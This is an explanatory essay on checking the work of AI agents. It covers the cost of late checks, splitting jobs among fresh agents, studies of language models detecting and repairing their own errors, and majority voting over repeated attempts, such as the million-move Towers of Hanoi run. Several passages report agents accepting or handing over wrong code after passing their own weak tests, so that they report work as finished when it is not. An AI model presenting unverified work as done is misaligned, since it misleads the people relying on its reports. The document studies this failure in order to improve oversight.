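When a check comes late, one early mistake can waste all the work that follows. With a perfect checker, the 95% agent needs about 105 step attempts to finish a 100-step task if it retries each step until that step passes. If it is checked only at the end and starts over after each failure, it needs about 169 full runs, or 16,900 step attempts.

Checks also cost something, so checking every step isn't always cheapest. The last two columns of this table add the cost of the checks to the cost of the steps, and use the cost of one step as the unit:

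| Check after every | Step attempts | Checks | Total if a check costs 1 step | Total if a check costs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 105 | 105 | 211 | 1,158 |
| 10 steps | 167 | 17 | 184 | 334 |
| 25 steps | 361 | 14 | 375 | 505 |
| 100 steps | 16,890 | 169 | 17,059 | 18,579 |

Checks that take more effort should be further apart, but checking only at the end is by far the worst choice. It wastes less work as the agent improves. At 99% per step, running to the end and restarting after a failure takes about 273 step attempts. Checking only at the end can also make sense for a very short chain, as in the three-step example from Demirer and colleagues.

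Checking early is even more valuable when the checker is imperfect. An unchecked run of 100 steps is right only 0.6% of the time, so nearly all the runs that reach a checker at the end are wrong. If the checker catches 99% of bad runs and rejects 5% of good ones, only 36% of the runs it accepts are right. Applying the same checker at every step raises that share to 95%.

Human checking time can decide whether a loop is worth running. Suppose a reviewer can check a run in a fifth of the time she would need to do the task herself. If the agent succeeds on one run in five, she reviews an average of five runs for every success, which takes as long as doing the task. The loop then saves no human time, even if the agent costs nothing to run.

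Automated checks usually use far fewer resources. The loop built by Polat and colleagues made about 1.75 times as many model calls as answering without checks. Generating eight answers and choosing the best took eight times as many. The loop looked up the correct value only after finding an error, so it needed less than a third as many lookups as a method that gave the model reference data for every question.

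These calculations assume that the agent can discard a failed attempt without consequences. That isn't true of a payment, a sent email or a deleted file, so the check has to come before the action. For example, an agent can prepare a payment and wait for approval. If it prepares 10,000 payments and 500 are wrong, a checker that catches 99% of errors lets 5 wrong payments through.

Some errors can't be found at the step where they happen. A programmer may choose a database design that seems fine until the program has thousands of users. Suppose the 95% agent finds each error only 20 steps later, then returns to the faulty step and redoes everything after it. A 100-step task then takes about 200 step attempts instead of 105. This assumes that the agent has saved its earlier work and can tell which step was wrong. Otherwise it may have to restart the task.

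### Handing work to fresh agents

A firm can split a long job into pieces and give each piece to a fresh agent. Some people argue that this makes failure more likely. If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent is most likely to fail near the start, and each fresh agent adds another risky start.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 40 hours. If its hazard rate falls during a task according to a Weibull curve with shape 0.7, it completes a 160-hour job 16% of the time. If the job is split equally among ten fresh agents, each completes its 16-hour piece 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

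The arithmetic is right for unchecked work, but splitting the job also creates places to check it. Here are the results when agents retry until their work passes, with agent work measured in the hours a person would need for the same work:

| Checker | Arrangement | Success | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | One agent, whole job | 100% | 997 hours |
| Perfect | Ten pieces | 100% | 230 hours |
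| 99% detection, 5% false alarms | One agent, whole job | 95% | 995 hours |
| 99% detection, 5% false alarms | Ten pieces | 95% | 241 hours |
| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | One agent, whole job | 48% | 499 hours |
| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | Ten pieces | 41% | 222 hours |
| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | Ten pieces and a final check | 77% | 436 hours |

With a good checker, splitting the job among ten fresh agents is as reliable as giving it to a single agent and takes about a quarter of the work. The argument against fresh agents is partly right when the checker is weak, since the ten agents then succeed 41% of the time and the single agent 48%, but the ten agents do less than half the work. Adding a final check of the assembled job raises their success rate to 77%, still with less work than the single agent, provided the final check can catch errors that earlier checks missed.

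The argument also depends on the hazard rate falling within a task, but the apparent fall may come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. If the hazard rate is constant, splitting a job does no harm even without checks. If an agent's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, a fresh agent may do better because it starts without those mistakes.

A handover does harm if the next agent doesn't learn what the last one found out. In Mittal's experiments, models did worse with a shortened history and a summary, which suggests that a brief note may not be enough. Splitting a task therefore works best when each piece has a clear result that a checker can test and the next agent can use without knowing how the last agent reached it.

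### What has to be measured

To predict what a loop will do, a firm needs to know the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the repair rate and how strongly errors are correlated. If the loop repairs answers, the firm also needs to know how often false alarms lead to spoiled ones. Scores from before and after checking aren't enough to work these out. Reitich cites a published test in which GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. It may have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. Finding out which happened requires a record of each answer before and after the review.

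The rates also depend on the details of the loop. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already worked and broke 28 of them. When it also received material from another model, it broke 100. A firm therefore has to measure the rates with the model, instructions and kind of work it will use.

A repair rate should be compared with the rate that guessing would produce. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* notes that if a model learns its answer to a four-option question was wrong and picks one of the other three at random, it will be right a third of the time. A repair rate of 33% on such a test is therefore no evidence that the model understood its mistake.

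Correlation is the hardest to measure, because the errors that matter most are the ones that no check finds. A tester has to establish the right answers independently of the checks, then count the errors that got past all of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one error in 500 escapes, the tester would need about 1,500 known errors, and the checks would have to catch every one. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would take about 30,000 steps to make that many errors.

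## Whether language models find and fix their own mistakes

Having a model check its own work requires no second model and no human time. Since 2023, some researchers have found that models improve their answers by reviewing them, while others have found that models make their answers worse. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the information and training the models had. In some studies, the model had only its own answer. In others, it also had a message that something was wrong or the results of tests it had run, and some models had been trained specifically to correct mistakes.

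"Self-correction" also covers three different abilities: detecting an error, locating it, and repairing it. A bookkeeper whose accounts don't balance has detected an error, but she still has to find the wrong entry and work out what it should have been. A model can fail at any of these. It can also skip the first two by solving the whole problem again and getting it right.

### Why the early results looked so good

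Two methods with clear reported gains made self-correction popular in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it using the criticism. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes down what went wrong with its last attempt and reads this before trying again.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that these gains depended on help that a real user couldn't give. Reflexion and a similar method by Kim and colleagues stopped revising once an answer matched the answer key, so the model couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. But replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options would have raised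 accuracy to about 88% after two rounds.

Huang and colleagues then took the answer key away. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. They called this intrinsic self-correction, because the model gets no new information from outside. Accuracy fell in nearly every case:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
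|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When asked to review its work, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review instruction on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and all three lowered accuracy.

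In one of Self-Refine's tests, the apparent benefit of reviewing came from better instructions. The model had to write a text that met certain constraints, and the review instruction explained the task better than the original instruction did. In a rerun, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But when Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the original instruction, the model scored 81.8 before reviewing, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1.

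In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly found no study in which models corrected themselves on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction did work when reliable feedback came from outside, or when the model had undergone large-scale fine-tuning (further training for the purpose). It also worked on a few tasks that suit it unusually well.

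### Looking again with nothing new

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) objected that Huang's instructions told the model to find problems with its answer, which pushed it to change correct answers. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to look for problems, it reasoned that snakes live in other places too and switched to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally whether its answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

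Liu and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. They argued that randomness can reverse a model's judgment of its own answer. Across six tests, the "find problems" wording lowered GPT-4's average accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5%, while the neutral wording raised it to 89.7%. The neutral wording improved all four of their main models, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. On the everyday-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5's gain was one question out of 1,221.

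The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles do. A badly worded review prompt does real damage to accuracy, while a neutral one mostly leaves answers unchanged. Liu and colleagues did find a much larger gain for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose average score rose from 73.7% to 85.4%. But its first answers to the school maths problems were worse than those of a model about a fifth of its size, so something other than ability had probably lowered their accuracy.

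Reviewing may be more useful for tasks with no single right answer that the model could change to a wrong one. In *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) repeatedly told a small model to make its text less toxic, and the text improved for several rounds before levelling off. They left out reasoning tasks because self-correction on those tasks is disputed.

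Newer models show which reasoning tasks suit self-review. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models answer and then revise with no outside help. The gains were largest on a logic puzzle called SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and asks for a set of values that satisfies them all. Finding such a set can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going down the list. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge:

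| Model | SAT, before | SAT, after | Expert questions, before | Expert questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 11% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 93% | 13.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 83% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for the expert questions) | 97% | 100% | 34% | 35% |

On SAT, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the expert questions, Gemini changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of only 1.3 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. It got 35% right at first, then changed more than a third of those to wrong answers, slightly more than it corrected. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target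 words, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

The study didn't compare reviewing with other uses of the same computing time, such as answering several times and taking the most common answer. Some of the gains on the expert questions may therefore come from trying the problem again rather than from noticing a mistake. SAT is a clearer case because the puzzle itself provides a reliable way to check an answer.

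### Detection, location and repair measured separately

A preprint from January 2026, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separately measured how well models detect, locate and correct their own errors. Three models each attempted 500 school maths problems and made 346 errors in total. Each model was then asked whether its wrong solution contained an error and, separately, asked to correct the solution. In another condition, the model first guessed which step was wrong and received this guess as a hint.

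| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| Errors | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Detected | 82% | 10% | 57% |
| Repaired without a hint | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Repaired with its own guess as a hint | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. This is possible because a model asked to check and correct a solution often solves the problem again, and the new solution may be right even if the model detected no error in the old one. GPT-3.5, by contrast, detected most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter of them.

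The detection rates are hard to interpret because they cover only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. For the same reason, the repair rates don't show how many correct solutions the models would have made wrong.

The paper emphasises that the strongest model, DeepSeek, repaired the smallest share of its errors, 16.7% compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, and three more repairs would have made the two rates about the same. All three models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer agents, discussed below, show the reverse pattern. The paper also concludes that hints about an error's location hurt every model, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without one.

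A model that misjudges where its mistake is can end up revising a step that was correct. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports a similar problem on longer tasks, where further attempts at repair are unlikely to help once an agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis. It recommends that agents test a diagnosis before attempting a repair.

Models do fix more of their mistakes when they are given the correct location of the error. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), programs checked 120 agent runs and restarted each flagged run from an earlier point with different kinds of help. Pointing to the error raised the success rate from 52% to 73%, rescuing 25 failed runs and breaking none that had succeeded. Restarting without help recovered only 16% of failures, so most of the improvement came from the information.

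### The same mistake from a user

A model may detect an error in somebody else's work and miss it in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in a user's message. Of the errors that models could correct in a user's message, they left an average of 64.5% uncorrected in their own answers. The figure was 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and tracking objects.

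The models already had the knowledge to correct their errors, since they often did so when the word "But" or "However" followed the error. Tsui suggests that models rarely correct themselves unprompted because they see few examples in training of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. This fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that ordinary models make more errors when their earlier answers contain errors.

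A much larger test of current coding agents shows that hiding who wrote the work is not a sufficient remedy when the work is finished software.

### A message that something is wrong

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, which they built from the histories of real open-source projects. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent handled the requests in order and built on its own earlier code. Hidden tests scored the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

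On average, agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but 51% of chains of requests. They completed 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking a feature that had worked. If each of 20 independent requests had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed about 36% of the time. When one earlier request had failed unnoticed, the next request was about twice as likely to fail.

Agents seldom repaired such failures by themselves. They fixed between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. When they got a single message that verification had failed and one chance to repair the code, they fixed between 28% and 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 30% to 60%, and GPT-6 Astra from 12% to 39%. Starting again on the same code without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from being told that something was wrong. With this message after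 every failed request, agents completed 59% of the chains instead of 51%.

Cuadron and Gupta gave two of the models the same message, with no details, after every failed repair. Over eight rounds, the share of failures repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the message without details.

False alarms did little harm. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, only about 2% of the unnecessary repairs broke it, and this is the rate of spoiled right answers that applies in the repair condition. Real repairs were riskier because an agent that fixed one feature sometimes broke another. The share of chains in which a working feature broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

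An agent that could supply the message itself wouldn't need anyone to watch it. To test whether models can do this, Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without telling it which model had written them. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the right code. No model's rejection rate for wrong code was more than 15 points above its rate for right code, and random guessing would make the two rates equal.

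This was a demanding test because the agents had already submitted the wrong code as finished, usually after running their own tests, so they would have already fixed many of the easier errors. But the remaining errors are the ones that matter to someone who receives the work.

### Agents that can repair what they don't notice

Some agents write a program and then leave it to run on its own, so the program needs checks that call the agent back if something goes wrong. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) asked agents to write such programs in five settings: two arcade games, a survival game, a service that adds and removes servers as demand changes, and a daily report compiled from several apps. The researchers then changed something in the environment, such as the effect of an action, and looked at cases where the program lost more than half its usual score.

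OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.1-sol, wrote checks that missed 52% and 55% of these failures in the arcade games, 64% in the server task and 89% in the report task. In the survival game, they caught all eight failures. A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their normal level, did better wherever the program had access to its own results. It missed only 7% to 9% of failures in the arcade games and the server task.

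When Cao and colleagues called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired most of the failures that its checks had missed. It fixed 69 of 77 in one arcade game, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in the report task. These rates are much higher than those for the programming chains, probably because the agent could run its program in the changed environment and see it fail.

The checks were poor partly because of the instructions. When the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6% in the arcade game and from 95% to zero in the report task. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100% of failures. An agent that detects failures poorly may therefore do better if it knows what the checks are for, but only if the model is strong enough.

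In simulations of a longer deployment, calling the agent at the right time recovered most of the lost score, while a perfect repairer that waited for the program's own checks recovered almost none.

### What agents' own tests catch

Coding agents normally check their work by running it, looking at the output and writing small tests, as well as by rereading it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied how well these checks work for ten agents that type commands into a computer. Each agent tried 89 tasks three times.

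The researchers tested whether an agent's first complete solution was already correct before the agent checked it. Three language models read the record of each run and marked where that solution first existed. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point on a fresh machine and scored the result with the official test. On 20 runs that people had labelled, the models agreed with those labels 77% to 87% of the time, so the rates below are estimates.

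One agent had to complete a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a full proof and ran it through a program that checks proofs. The program rejected line 13, and its error message showed the agent both that there was a mistake and where. The agent worked out that it had applied a rule in the wrong direction, changed that part and ran the program again, and the proof passed.

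Agents checked their first complete solution more than 99% of the time. About 90% of correct solutions passed, and when a check reported an error, the solution was wrong about 93% of the time. But the checks detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and agents repaired only 49% of the errors they detected.

The strongest agents failed in a different way from the weakest ones:

| Agent | First solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired |
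|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% |

Strong agents repaired about three times as large a share of their detected errors as the weakest agent did, but they detected a smaller share of their errors. One likely reason for the lower detection rate is that strong agents avoid obvious errors in their first solutions, so the errors that remain are harder to see. These results partly support the January preprint's idea that stronger models make deeper errors, but not the claim that stronger models are worse at repairing them.

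Tests that an agent writes itself can be much weaker checks than running a proof checker or opening a finished file. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, found that the agent's own test passed at the end of 74% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. If the agent misreads a requirement, its own test may contain the same mistake, which is less likely with those other checks.

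Agents again had more trouble noticing errors than repairing them. In 94.9% of cases, agents that had failed a stage never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of those.

### The measured rates in the loop formula

At the rates from Luo and colleagues, an agent's own checks flag 61.4% of wrong solutions and 9.75% of right ones, so passing the checks multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.3. Only 32% of the agent's first solutions were right. If the agent hands over a first solution only when it passes, the formula predicts that 52% of those handed over will be right. The measured figure was 51.5%.

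Agents also repair some of their own mistakes. Out of 100 first solutions by an average agent, 32 are right and 68 are wrong. The agent detects 42 of the wrong ones and repairs 21 of those, which would bring the number of right solutions to 53. The actual share of final solutions that were right was slightly higher, at 57%. The detection rate counts only the first round of checks, so the agents probably caught more errors later. The gap was much larger for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a predicted share of 60% and an actual share of 77%.

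We can also use the formula to see whether better detection or better repair would help more. These are the predicted shares of final solutions that are right, assuming that checking never spoils a right one:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With the measured rates | 27% | 68% |
| If it detected every error | 33% | 88% |
| If it repaired every error it detected | 73% | 74% |

The small model mostly needs to get better at repairing errors, while GPT-5.5 mostly needs to detect more of its own. The 88% may be too high, because the errors GPT-5.5 misses could also be harder to repair than the ones it finds.

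Checks of this quality are far from enough for long tasks. Without checking, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes 0.6% of 100-step tasks. If it repaired its errors at the average measured rates, it would complete about 3%. If it discarded each rejected step and retried until an attempt passed, it would complete about 11%. Both figures assume that rates measured on whole, difficult tasks also apply to single steps, and the second also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success.

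### Training models to correct themselves

Ordinary training rewards a good first answer, so a model may never learn how to correct a mistake. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several attempts to train a model to revise its own answers. They too found that models without this training became less accurate when they reviewed their work.

Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, sometimes revise an earlier step of their working. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into the working. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43% of school maths problems and 82% of harder ones. DeepSeek's R1 models did so in fewer than 6% of the school maths problems, but in 55% to 78% of those problems they gave the right final answer while leaving the error in the working. A person who checked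 the working would therefore find a mistake in many right answers. Models may find it harder to notice errors that follow from their own misunderstanding than errors inserted by researchers.

Luo and colleagues tried to teach a model directly to check its work. A small model, the student, worked on a task until it had a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over with instructions to check the solution, repair any error and check again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution and removed the checking instructions from them. They then trained the student to continue from its first attempt as the stronger model had, but not to imitate the attempt itself.

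They compared this with the usual approach, in which the student learns from complete runs by the stronger model. Both versions used the same tasks and about 7,500 examples for each student:

| Student | Before training | Trained on complete runs | Trained on checking its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46% | 55% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38% | 45% | 50% |

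The usual approach shows the student model how to check a stronger model's solutions, but the student will have to check its own, which contain different mistakes. Slightly more than half of the improvement from the new method came after the first complete solution, when the students check and repair their work. The rest came from better first solutions, although the researchers hadn't trained the students to write those. After training, the students changed fewer than 2% of all solutions from right to wrong.

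Students trained on checking also kept most of their ability at a different task, fixing bugs in existing software. Training on complete runs cut the smallest model's success rate on this task from 62% to 36%, while training on checking lowered it only to 60%. The best student still failed more than a third of the tasks in the main test.

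## Voting among repeated attempts

A model may give the right answer more often than any single wrong one, even if it can't detect its own mistakes. In that case, asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer can remove many of its mistakes without checking any of the answers. This method removes more mistakes when the attempts go wrong in different ways.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

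Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, so tube failures were frequent. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from unreliable parts. One method is to make three copies of a circuit and add a component that passes on the majority result. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time.

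The component that counts the votes can also fail, and von Neumann calculated that three-way voting holds errors down only if it fails less than one time in six. He also showed that large bundles of parallel copies could make a machine as reliable as its designer wanted, if the parts failed rarely enough and independently. With language models, an ordinary program counts the votes almost perfectly, but it is much harder to get attempts that fail independently.

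### One agent for every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER that used voting to get a small language model through a puzzle of more than a million moves.

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. When leading models wrote out the whole solution themselves, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

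In MAKER, each agent makes a single move. Its instructions contain the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a procedure to follow. If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. It replies with its move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next agent. That agent sees nothing else from the earlier steps, so it can't become more error-prone from reading a history of mistakes, as the models did in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues.

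For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. It discards and replaces replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that replies tend to run long when the model's reasoning goes wrong. In one such reply, the model misread which disks were free to move, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and kept reconsidering until it hit the length limit.

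### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose a model gets a move right with probability $p$ and otherwise always makes the same mistake. This is the worst case, because wrong votes are hardest to beat when they all agree. The chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The formula is easier to understand as odds. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any series that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead produces a series that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original series has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such series, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. A model that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1 on a single vote, and requiring a lead of three raises them to $99^3$, or 970,299 to 1.

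Over a million moves, odds of about a million to one aren't quite good enough. The chance of getting every move right is about 36%. A lead of four raises it to about 99%. For this model, each extra vote of lead makes the longest manageable task about 99 times longer:

| Lead required | Longest task with a 90% chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10 moves |
| 2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 100,000 |
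| 4 | about 10 million |
| 5 | about 1 billion |

The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Without voting, a model could make only about one error in 9.5 million moves if it were to have the same 90% chance of completing a million moves without an error.

Waiting for a lead also takes fewer votes on average than using a fixed number. If the 99% model votes five times on every move, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 moves. If it votes until one answer leads by three, the winner is wrong about once in a million moves, and the average move needs only 3.06 votes because the first three nearly always agree.

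The average number of votes per move is roughly $k/(2p-1)$. This stays small for an accurate model but becomes enormous as $p$ approaches 50%. For a 90% chance of completing a million moves, the requirements are:

| Per-step success rate | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | 20,100 |

The total number of votes rises only slightly faster than the length of the task. A task 100 times longer has 100 times as many moves, and the 99% model needs about one more vote on each. The votes on a move can run at the same time, so voting does not have to slow the work down much.

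Splitting the task into single moves keeps the amount of computing low. If each agent made 1,000 moves in a row, hardly any replies would be entirely correct, and the program would take a very long time to collect matching replies. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the 99% model would then need about 23,000 times as much computing per move to reach the same lead. With 100 moves per agent, it would need 2.7 times as much.

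### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random samples of moves to find the cheapest one that was reliable enough. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano cost the least per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected total cost of the proprietary models. Its error rate was around one in 1,000, low enough for a lead of three votes to suffice. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice, which was a good sign that its errors were independent. However, a sample of that size could easily miss a few moves among a million that the model tends to get wrong.

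MAKER then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only three votes, and the number still undecided shrank rapidly after that.

But move 10,241 took 18 votes. At least eight of these must have been wrong, which would practically never happen on a move with an error rate of one in 1,000. One peg held a pile with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. In some replies the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies put disk 13 in different places in the pile, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. Extra samples confirmed that the right answer was the most common, but the model had come close to favouring a single wrong answer.

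Discarding bad replies mainly reduced the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been one or two such moves in the whole run. There were many more when the program accepted very long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and discarding those replies removed some of the excess. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate.

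### What made the puzzle suitable

Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan, so the agents only had to carry it out. The position of 20 disks fits on a line or two and is all the next agent needs to know, whereas an agent fixing a program may need to know why an earlier one abandoned another approach. Every correct reply also contains the same move and position, so a program can count the votes by matching identical answers. Two good summaries of a contract will almost never match word for word. A model could decide which answers mean the same thing, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but then its mistakes would affect the count. Finally, the right move was always the most common answer, even on move 10,241.

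The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle perfectly. They used the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out a very long task. Because they knew the right answer to every move, they could measure error rates before paying for the full run. Firms usually don't have the right answers in advance for the work they need done.

The same researchers also had models make the plan themselves, for multiplying large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two easier ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This relaxes the condition that the plan be supplied in advance, but a multiplication still has a single right answer that a program can compare digit by digit.

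### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting selects the most common answer, which on some steps is wrong. Suppose a model gets a step right 40% of the time and makes the same error the other 60%. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but a vote that continues until one answer leads by three is right only 23% of the time, and one that requires a lead of ten is right less than 2% of the time. One such step is enough to ruin a million-step task. Raising the required lead to protect the other steps makes an error on this one more likely.

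The right answer can win with 40% of the votes if the rest are scattered, for example among six wrong answers with 10% each. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player slides and jumps checkers to swap a row of $n$ red ones with a row of $n$ blue ones, starting with one empty cell between them. The solution takes only $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. As in MAKER, each agent received the strategy and the current position and chose one move, and the program accepted a move once it led by three votes. With 11 checkers on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 13 on each side, which takes 195 moves, the model failed every time.

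The model was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Typically it lost track of a long row of red checkers and wrote down a board with one piece missing.

Pushkin and Abbé didn't fully test MAKER, because they used its voting rule without its rule for discarding replies. MAKER accepted a reply only if it contained each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the checkers would have rejected a board with a missing piece, and the right answer might then have won the vote. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that such rules can deal with consistent errors in general, and a count would miss a wrong board that had the right number of pieces.

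Their own remedy, called LEAD, has the model approach a difficult move from different starting points. If the first votes on a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves in a row, sometimes starting from the current position and sometimes from the one before it. The program takes the disputed move from each series and counts those as votes. This can work because a model may stumble on a move when it comes first but not when it comes in the middle of a sequence. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. These are the success rates for o4-mini:

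| Checkers per side | Moves | Voting alone | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

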